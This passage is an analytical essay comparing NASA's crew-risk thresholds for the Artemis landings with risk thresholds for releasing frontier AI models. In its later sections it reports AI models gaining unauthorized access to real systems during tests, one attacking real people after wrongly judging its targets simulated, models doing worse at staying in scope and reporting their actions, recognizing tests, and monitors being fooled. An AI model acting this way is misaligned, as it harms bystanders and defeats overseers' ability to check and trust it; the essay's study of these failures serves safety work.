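Artemis III would be the first operational use of the lunar Starship, which needs refueling in space, something nobody had done. It would also be the first use of new spacesuits, the first crewed lunar landing since 1972 and the first near the lunar south pole. Orion and Starship would have to dock in lunar orbit for the first time. The panel called this a "stacking of firsts" that raised the risk and reduced the margin, as quoted in *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. It formally recommended rethinking the mission and perhaps spreading the firsts over several flights, according to SpaceQ's *NASA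 faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

Two days after the report, Administrator Jared Isaacman changed Artemis III to a 2027 test in Earth orbit, in which Orion will dock with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing. He moved the first landing to Artemis IV, in 2028.

NASA had motives besides safety. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that SpaceX had privately told NASA in the fall of 2025 that Starship could not land a crew in June 2027. NASA therefore had no lander for the original mission and a good use for the spare time. It also chose a low orbit to save its last upper stage of the current type for Artemis IV, according to Ars Technica's *NASA provides some details about Artemis III, but hard decisions remain* (2026).

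The panel listed the new steps and asked which ones NASA could try somewhere safer. If the docking system has a flaw, a crew in Earth orbit can come home in Orion, but astronauts returning from the lunar surface would die if they could not reach Orion. The estimates already put Starship within the thresholds, so a strict P(LOC) test would have given NASA no reason to make the change.

Still, an extra crewed flight adds its own risk. Suppose the test in Earth orbit has a P(LOC) of 1 in 200 (an invented figure) and the landing would otherwise be at 1 in 30. The test lowers the total risk if it improves the landing to better than about 1 in 35. If two landings benefit equally, each needs to improve only to about 1 in 32. A full rehearsal with the lander should achieve gains this small, so the change was very probably worthwhile for the crews.

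### What the lander tests leave out

The rehearsal can't cover the landing or the ascent, which depend on uncrewed test flights to the Moon. The inspector general found that these would differ from the real missions in important ways. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The test landers don't have to carry life support or an airlock, and Starship doesn't have to carry its elevator.
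- Without this equipment they will weigh less and need less propellant, so NASA won't see the full refueling sequence before a crew depends on it.
- Starship must lift off from the surface and fire its engines but need not reach orbit. Blue Origin's test does include reaching orbit.
- Neither company has to demonstrate the whole return, from the surface to docking.

NASA officials said they had left out life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule. Extra equipment on a test vehicle adds cost and time, and engineers can test much of it on Earth. But lunar dust clogged filters and stuck to seals during Apollo, and a test at the Moon could have shown how it affects the new hardware. Leaving out the ascent to orbit is harder to defend, because a crew on the surface has no other way to leave.

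NASA has also ruled out a rescue capability for the early landings. Officials told the inspector general that a rescue would require extra supplies, a safe place for the crew to wait, and a mission that could be assembled and launched quickly. Keeping a spare Orion or lander ready would be expensive.

The possibility of rescue greatly changes the risk a fault poses to the crew. Suppose that on 1 landing in 50, a fault disables the lander on the surface but leaves the crew alive. If a rescue worked 98% of the time, as NASA assumes for a crew at the space station, the risk of losing the crew to this fault would be 1 in 2,500. Without a rescue, the risk is 1 in 50, which is four fifths of the 1 in 40 allowance.

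NASA examines such situations in crew survival analyses, in which it assumes a catastrophe such as a fire and looks for a way the crew could reach safety. The inspector general found that NASA does these analyses too late to influence the design cheaply, considers only one catastrophe at a time, and doesn't properly cover a crew that survives the first emergency and then has to last for days in a damaged vehicle. NASA agreed to update the analyses.

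### The panel's October warning

By October, ASAP was worried about Artemis IV for much the same reasons. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reports that the panel welcomed the new Artemis III but planned to recommend that NASA re-examine the objectives, and potentially the architecture, of the Artemis IV landing. The panel also wanted a detailed plan of ground and flight tests for every objective.

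Panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, said NASA had told the panel that fueling the lander would take 22 launches. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it would take six to eight. The inspector general's report had given a range of 10 to 20. If each launch had a 98% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be 64% for 22 launches and 87% for seven. However, SpaceX could replace a lost tanker, and the fueling takes place before the crew leaves Earth. The number of launches therefore affects the schedule and the chance of mission failure more than P(LOC).

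Precourt's other points concern direct risks to the crew. Artemis IV would be the first mission to use cryogenic propellants on the lunar surface. Apollo's landers used propellants that ignite on contact, and Apollo crews had more ways to abort. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing, followed by an engine restart, before a crew attempts to land. SpaceX plans that test for late 2027, after a first transfer of cryogenic propellant in orbit early that year. Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon before January 2029 and ahead of China, which leaves little time to correct any problems the tests reveal.

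In its own update the next day, NASA announced that both companies had simplified their landers and changed how they plan to operate them so that they could be ready for 2028. The agency will not choose between the two until testing makes the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). NASA was still describing its plans as an acceleration on 4 November, when Deal's *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (2026) reported on progress towards Artemis III.

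Keeping both landers in contention is prudent because it lets NASA reject one without giving up the landing. The simplified designs are harder to judge from outside. A lander with fewer parts and fewer refueling flights may well be safer, but designers can also simplify a vehicle by removing backups. NASA could help by publishing each lander's estimated P(LOC) before and after the changes, along with the hazards that account for the difference, even if it doubts the totals.

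## Frontier AI: risk numbers as targets or as pass-fail gates

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face a decision rather like NASA's before a launch. They must choose whether to train or release a model when its worst possible failures have never happened and nobody can measure how likely they are. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each company could define its thresholds by estimated risk, as NASA does with P(LOC), or by other measures, such as a model's capabilities.

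### Proposed limits and current rules

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared three kinds of limit.

| What it limits | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk | Pick out models that need closer scrutiny |
| Capability | The model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Trigger extra safeguards |
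| Risk | A release must not raise the chance of a given harm by more than a stated amount | Help set the capability limits, and serve as one consideration in a decision |

Only a limit on risk refers directly to harm. But Koessler and colleagues did not think anyone could estimate AI risk well enough to base decisions on the estimate alone. Few incidents have occurred, and researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, which is also NASA's stated view of P(LOC).

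The paper proposes no number for AI. Among the numbers it collects from other industries, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require a number either. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can express these estimates in words such as "moderate". They must define risk tiers by capability and may include risk estimates in the definitions. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail, and may proceed only if they find the risks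 acceptable.

This is formally a pass-fail gate, but each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that a developer must at least set that level in advance, so it can't change it just before a release. NASA's 2010 handbook lacked that protection.

The developers' own frameworks mostly describe capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 10% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attached no probability to that harm.

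The framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach this level. The framework still allowed a release at that point but required stronger safeguards.

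Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because Astra was close to the threshold. NASA likewise changed Constellation's requirement once it knew what the design could do. A revision at that point may make the rules stricter or looser, so a developer should publish both versions and its reasons for the change.

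### A gate that worked without a probability

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes two evaluations in which OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor. One concerned staying within the scope the user had authorized, and the other, reporting the actions it had taken. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

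OpenAI could make this decision by comparing two models on the same kinds of test, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A flaw in a test would often affect both results in the same direction. For much the same reason, NASA's analysts trust PRA more for comparing designs than for forecasting accidents.

However, comparing a model with its predecessor can't show whether the predecessor was safe enough. Each model in a series could do slightly better than the last while all of them remained too dangerous. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could have lowered it. The case is a single example of a developer holding to its own standard when doing so delayed a product.

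### The arguments for each

The main argument for a gate is that people relax targets under pressure. Constellation relaxed its loss-of-crew target from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270 when its capsule fell short. That change was mostly a correction, but an AI developer with a finished model and impatient customers could give similar reasons for relaxing a target that didn't need correcting. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to call an estimate acceptable after they have seen it. A limit fixed in advance removes that option and obliges a company to act on the estimate.

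The main argument for a target is that a gate based on an unverifiable number gives companies a reason to model risk optimistically. A company can get below the limit by making its AI model safer, which takes time and may make the product less useful, or by changing an assumption, which takes almost no effort. Koessler and colleagues warn about artificially low estimates with a "veneer of plausibility". NASA had the same difficulty with spacecraft, but its analysts at least had failure records for valves and engines.

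The paper suggests that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give different parts of the calculation to different assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it. Nobody could then easily adjust their estimates to get the total they wanted. But someone still has to combine the estimates, and the steps are not independent. A group skilled enough to acquire a pathogen is more likely to succeed at the later steps too, so multiplying the average probabilities would understate the risk.

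These arguments can both be right if they apply to different things. A pass-fail gate works well for results that an outsider can check, such as a failed test or a missing safeguard. An estimated probability works better as a target, though it can also serve as a one-way limit. An estimate above the limit stops a release, but one below it never justifies a release by itself. On paper, NASA's safety threshold works this way.

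### A release under NASA-like rules

The following example applies NASA's practice to an imaginary AI model. All the probabilities and limits in it are invented.

A regulator first defines a reference release, the equivalent of a design reference mission. In this release, the developer offers the model through its own service for a year, with tools and internet access. The regulator counts any event that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without the model.

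The period has to start with training, because a model can do harm before its release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A definition that started at release would exclude such events, just as a definition of loss of crew that started at liftoff would exclude a fire on the launch pad.

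The regulator then sets a tolerable maximum of 1 in 10,000 per release. If companies made 20 releases in a year, each at the maximum, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 500. To hold the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to limit each release to 1 in 200,000.

The next step is to set a margin for unknown and underappreciated risk. For a novel system built in a hurry by an organization that doesn't put safety first, NASA's handbook suggests a ratio of 5. If that description fits the developer, its calculated risk can be no more than 1 in 50,000. Before training starts, the regulator and developer also agree on a stricter design target of 1 in 100,000.

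Analysts then estimate the known risk:

| Route to a catastrophe | Chance of an attempt | Chance that safeguards miss it | Chance that it then kills 1,000 people | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with the model's help | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure with the model's help | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Harmful action by the model against its instructions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
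| All three | | | | 1 in 40,000 |

The total risk is above the limit of 1 in 50,000, so the release stops. Engineers cut the misuse filters' miss rate from 1 attempt in 50 to 1 in 100, which lowers the total to 1 in 57,000. They also improve the monitor that checks the model's own actions, cutting its miss rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 50. The total is now 1 in 87,000, which is within the limit but still short of the target.

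The developer could have passed without improving the model. If its analysts had put the chance of an attempted biological attack at 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 20, the original total would have been 1 in 53,000, which meets the limit. No test of the model can check that estimate, so nobody could have proved them wrong. The regulator should therefore choose the analysts who estimate inputs like this one.

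### Rules that need no probability

The regulator adds a few fixed rules that do not depend on the estimate. One is failure tolerance, which means no single failure may allow a catastrophe. An isolated computer environment would not pass if one wrong setting could let the model reach the outside world. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI found that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

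Another rule requires the backup safeguards to be different in kind. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically have one frontier model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. If each monitor misses 1 harmful action in 20, two independent monitors would both miss only 1 in 400. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a trick that fools both, they would both miss about 1 in 39, so the second monitor would add little, as would a second parachute controller of the same design.

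The regulator could also require every new model to stay within its authorized scope and report its own actions at least as well as its predecessor did, a requirement GPT-6.1 Astra would not have met.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. Applying an ASARP test would mean judging whether the reduction in risk justified the cost of that extra computing. A much larger cost could be proportionate for a risk to thousands of people.

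### Who signs

The hypothetical model meets the limit and the fixed rules but misses its design target. The developer's head of safety must first decide whether to concur, and should have a budget and a career that don't depend on the release. Engineers who object can use a formal dissent procedure like NASA's. One named executive then decides whether to accept a calculated risk of 1 in 87,000 or spend more time trying to reach 1 in 100,000.

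Some of this already exists in weaker forms. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the EU code commits developers to clear responsibilities for risk "across all levels of the organisation". Starliner showed how easily responsibility becomes unclear when several bodies share it, so a single signature would be a useful addition.

The code also has developers state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for proceeding would no longer hold. NASA had no such statement for Starliner's thrusters. In the example, the executive's acceptance could lapse if monthly tests showed that the monitor missed more than 1 in 50 harmful actions.

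Developers would also have to assemble their evidence earlier than for a launch-style review at the end. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says they are unlikely to be as rigorous soon as those for aviation or nuclear power.

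Finally, an outside panel reads the evidence and the dissents and publishes its opinion. Like NASA's panel, it can only advise, but the regulator can refuse a release whose risk exceeds the tolerable maximum or that breaks a fixed rule.

### The people at risk are not volunteers

Astronauts accept the danger of a flight in order to fly, and NASA's rules require the consent of the people exposed. Most people whom an AI catastrophe could kill have not consented to the risk, and some may never use the model. This is a strong reason not to apply NASA's 1 in 270 limit to AI.

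NASA's rules for bystanders are a better starting point. In the Hubble study, the chance that falling debris would hurt or kill anyone had to be below 1 in 10,000, a limit 37 times stricter than the one for capsule crews. Koessler and colleagues cite similar limits elsewhere. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

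By that standard, the invented maximum of 1 in 10,000 is generous, because it is as lenient as a limit for a single death but covers events that kill at least 1,000 people. British authorities consider that probability unacceptable for an accident of that size in the transport of dangerous substances.

Since developers can't ask everyone for consent, a government has to decide on the public's behalf. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Regulators would also have to weigh benefits that a launch doesn't have, such as medical discoveries that might save many lives. A regulator that counted only the risks could cause deaths by delaying a useful model.

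### The developer judges its own work

For Crew Dragon and Starliner, companies built the capsules and NASA decided whether to fly in them. An AI developer usually builds the model and also decides whether to release it. NASA's wish for a second crew capsule influenced its decisions about Starliner, and an AI developer's wish to see its model succeed is probably at least as strong, because it competes with other developers.

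Competition can distort the risk estimate as well. For hazards that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the risk that a model adds. If similar models are already on sale, a new one may add very little. Every developer could then justify releasing a dangerous model by saying that its rivals had done so or soon would. A regulator can avoid this by setting the same baseline for all developers, such as the risk that would exist without any frontier models.

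### Few failures, and no agreed way to count them

NASA's analysts borrowed failure rates from other rockets and even from power plants. AI analysts have few comparable records, and the ones they have give wildly different rates:

| What evaluators examined | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 transcripts of Claude in cybersecurity tests, with possible internet access | 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 |
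| About 481 million Claude transcripts of many kinds | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |
| 43 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 1 in 5 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents, and the last from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the UK test, evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access, and the developer's safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The test had only 43 runs, so the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

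None of these rates measures the risk of releasing a model to customers. In many transcripts from the largest search, the model had little opportunity to do harm, whereas the UK test gave it an unusually good opportunity. A developer that wanted a reassuring number could cite the second row and a critic could cite the third, and both would be quoting real data. NASA avoids some of this confusion by specifying the mission, and AI evaluators would need to specify the access, tools and safeguards just as carefully.

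Anthropic's searches also illustrate unknown risk. The first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and staff found a fourth incident when they later examined that set.

AI has one large advantage over spaceflight because trials are cheap. Evaluators can run a model thousands of times and measure how often a monitor misses a planted attack, while NASA couldn't launch Challenger that many times to see how often the joint failed. These trials can support the estimates in the middle column of the table for the invented release, but not estimates of the chance that someone attempts an attack or that an attack kills 1,000 people.

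### The system may recognize the test

Unlike a booster seal, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's own results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, evidence from inside the model indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

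Suppose that a model completes 1,000 test runs without a harmful action. If it behaves the same way in use, the result rules out a rate of harmful actions above about 1 in 334 runs, at 95% confidence. If it recognized 43% of the runs as tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only 570 runs count, and the result rules out only rates above about 1 in 191. That weaker bound is tolerable, but if the model would do harm only in situations that no test resembles, the 1,000 runs provide no evidence about the danger.

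Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In the UK incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

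The investigators recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. A bad result should therefore count nearly in full, while a good one should count for less than it would in a test of a seal or a valve. This asymmetry is another argument for the one-way limit, since test failures can justify stopping a release but clean tests can't establish that the probability of catastrophe is very low.

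### Each model is a new vehicle, and one failure may be final

NASA's safety goals assume that a vehicle gets safer as engineers fix the faults that flights reveal. AI developers replace their models much faster than NASA replaces its spacecraft, and a new model can be harder to control than the old one. AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that finding, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

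In the invented example, the developer reached 1 in 87,000 partly because its monitor missed only 1 harmful action in 50. If the next model's actions were harder to interpret and the same monitor missed 1 in 10, the total risk would rise to 1 in 36,000, above the limit. Approval for one model should therefore not carry over to the next, even if the safeguards are identical.

The last and most serious difference is that an AI catastrophe might leave no comparable chance to learn, particularly if people could not regain control of the system. NASA learned how dangerous the booster joint and the foam were through accidents, and the repairs after each one made later flights safer. A safe record also could not confirm such a small risk in advance, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no worse than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe.

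This strengthens the case for a gate, but it does not make the probability any easier to verify. A better response is to apply the strictest gates to irreversible steps. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, although it can't undo harm the model has already done. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall those copies if it later finds that the model is dangerous. The developer could start with a small group of vetted users and widen access as results came in, much as NASA moved the first docking of Orion with a lunar lander to Earth orbit, where the crew could still come home.
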